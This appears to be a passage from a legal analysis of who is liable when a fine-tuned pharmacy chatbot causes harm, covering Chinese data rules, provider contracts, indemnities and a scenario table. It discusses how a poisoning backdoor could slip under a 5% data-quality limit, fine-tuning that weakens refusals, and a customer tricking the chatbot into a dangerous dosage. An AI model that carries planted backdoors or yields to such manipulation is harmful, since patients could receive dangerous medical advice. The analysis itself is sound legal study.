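China regulates fine-tuning data more directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services for the public cover pretraining and later "optimisation training", which includes fine-tuning. Companies must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take steps to make the data accurate and diverse. A pharmacy chain that offered its chatbot to the Chinese public would have these duties itself, even if it accessed the model through another company's interface.

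In a 2024 technical document, a national standards committee told companies not to use a data source if more than 5% of its material was illegal or harmful. This limit keeps out very bad sources but does little against poisoning. A source with 10,000 examples could pass with 400 bad ones, more than four times as many as the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo required.

### What providers' contracts require

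Providers' contracts are often more specific than the law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not suggest that the AI has professional credentials or automate high-stakes medical actions without human review. The pharmacy chain can probably let its chatbot explain how to store insulin. Its use of the chatbot would be harder to defend if the chatbot told a particular patient to change her dose and no pharmacist was involved, or if the chain called it "your online pharmacist".

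The policies also ban fraud, deceit and attempts to get around OpenAI's safeguards, so a malicious developer breaks the contract as well as the law. Their ban on "unsolicited safety testing" could worry honest developers, who need to test their own models with harmful requests. OpenAI tells developers to evaluate their fine-tuned models, so it presumably doesn't object to ordinary tests, but a cautious pharmacy might ask for written confirmation.

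Another rule could limit how the pharmacy chain replaces its model when OpenAI retires it in January. OpenAI prohibits customers from using its models or their outputs to prepare training data for a model intended to replace OpenAI's. The chain could most obviously train an open-weight successor on the old chatbot's conversations, but the rule expressly covers outputs collected during normal use of a product. Unless its agreement permits that use, the chain may have to go back to its pharmacists' own answers.

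#### Who must police end users

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require business customers to ensure that their end users follow the documentation when using its models through the API. If a pharmacy is the customer and one of its users wants a forged prescription, the contract therefore makes the pharmacy, not OpenAI, responsible for dealing with him. OpenAI can withdraw the pharmacy's access if it fails to do so.

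Other providers place similar burdens on the developer. Thinking Machines Lab's terms don't oblige the company to monitor anyone. Anthropic's usage policy, which also binds Amazon's Claude customers, adds duties for medical products. The September 2025 version requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it reaches consumers and the business to disclose that it used AI. A chatbot that answers at midnight with no pharmacist on duty could hardly meet the review requirement if its answers count as medical guidance.

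#### Who compensates whom

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. OpenAI promises to cover its interface customers if an outsider claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. If a publisher sued the pharmacy because the chatbot reproduced pages of the publisher's drug guide, OpenAI would normally have to cover the claim, unless the chatbot did so because of a training file the pharmacy had no right to use. The pharmacy could therefore lose the indemnity if the contractor had secretly copied his answers from the guide, even if the pharmacy didn't know.

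This indemnity doesn't cover a patient who takes a wrong dose. Under the service terms, OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and the customer is responsible for obeying the law in medical uses. In Europe, OpenAI might also rely on the disclaimer about health conditions to avoid the new duty to help customers who turn its system into a high-risk one. But the disclaimer may not be clear enough for that, because it doesn't mention high-risk systems. Even if it is, OpenAI would still have to make a written agreement with the legal provider of a high-risk system that uses its model.

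Customers can also indemnify a model's maker. The contract terms that Orrick recommends, for example, would make customers reimburse the maker for certain fines. That promise has some value when it comes from a large pharmacy chain, but almost none from a fraudster using a false name.

#### Why a contract does not bind an injured outsider

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. OpenAI and the pharmacy can agree that the pharmacy will bear every loss, but a child who received the wrong dose can still sue either company if the law allows it. The agreement only affects how the companies divide the damages between themselves afterwards. If the pharmacy has gone bankrupt, OpenAI may have to pay all of the damages.

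The pharmacy's customers may have clicked to accept its terms of use, which could include limits on what they can claim. The new Product Liability Directive makes such limits ineffective against an injured person. American courts are more willing to enforce them, though often not for serious negligence. The terms wouldn't bind a child whose father used the chatbot.

### The pharmacy's position

The table shows how these rules apply to a chatbot that the chain launches after the new directive takes effect, if the EU country concerned has adopted the directive and the chain uses a hosted service with terms like OpenAI's.

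| What happens | European Union | United States | Contract with the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management trains the chatbot to sell a worthless slimming pill | The chain is liable for injuries and may face penalties for deceiving consumers | Customers can sue the chain for fraud | The chain breaks the ban on deceit and can lose its access |
| Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, and a customer is harmed | The chain is probably liable without proof of carelessness, and the provider may be too | The customer can sue the chain for negligence; a claim against the provider is less certain | The chain is responsible for medical use, and the copyright indemnity doesn't help |
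| A bribed contractor plants advice to take a supplement | The chain owes the patient full compensation and can pursue the contractor | The contractor is liable, and so is the chain if it failed to take reasonable care | The chain can't shift the loss to the provider |
| The base model contains a hidden fault that injures a patient | The chain and the model's maker may each owe the full amount | The patient may sue the maker over a defective component | The provider's terms may limit what the chain can recover, but not what the patient can claim |
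| A customer tricks the chatbot into tripling his dose and takes it | A court may reduce or refuse compensation | His own fault reduces or defeats his claim in most states | The chain had to ensure that he followed the rules |
| He gives the tablets to a friend | The friend can sue him and perhaps the companies | Same | Neither company's contract binds the friend |
| The chatbot reveals a patient's old emails | Data-protection law lets the patient claim compensation from the chain | Regulators can enforce health-privacy rules; the patient's own claim depends on state law | The chain must have had the right to upload the emails |

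The provider's legal position is the least settled. In Europe and the United States, it may depend on how closely the provider took part in making the customised model, and no court has yet decided whether running a customer's training job is enough. A provider that screened the training file, tested the model and filtered its answers would have good evidence of care in a negligence case, but in a product liability case the same work might help a patient argue that the provider had kept control of the model.
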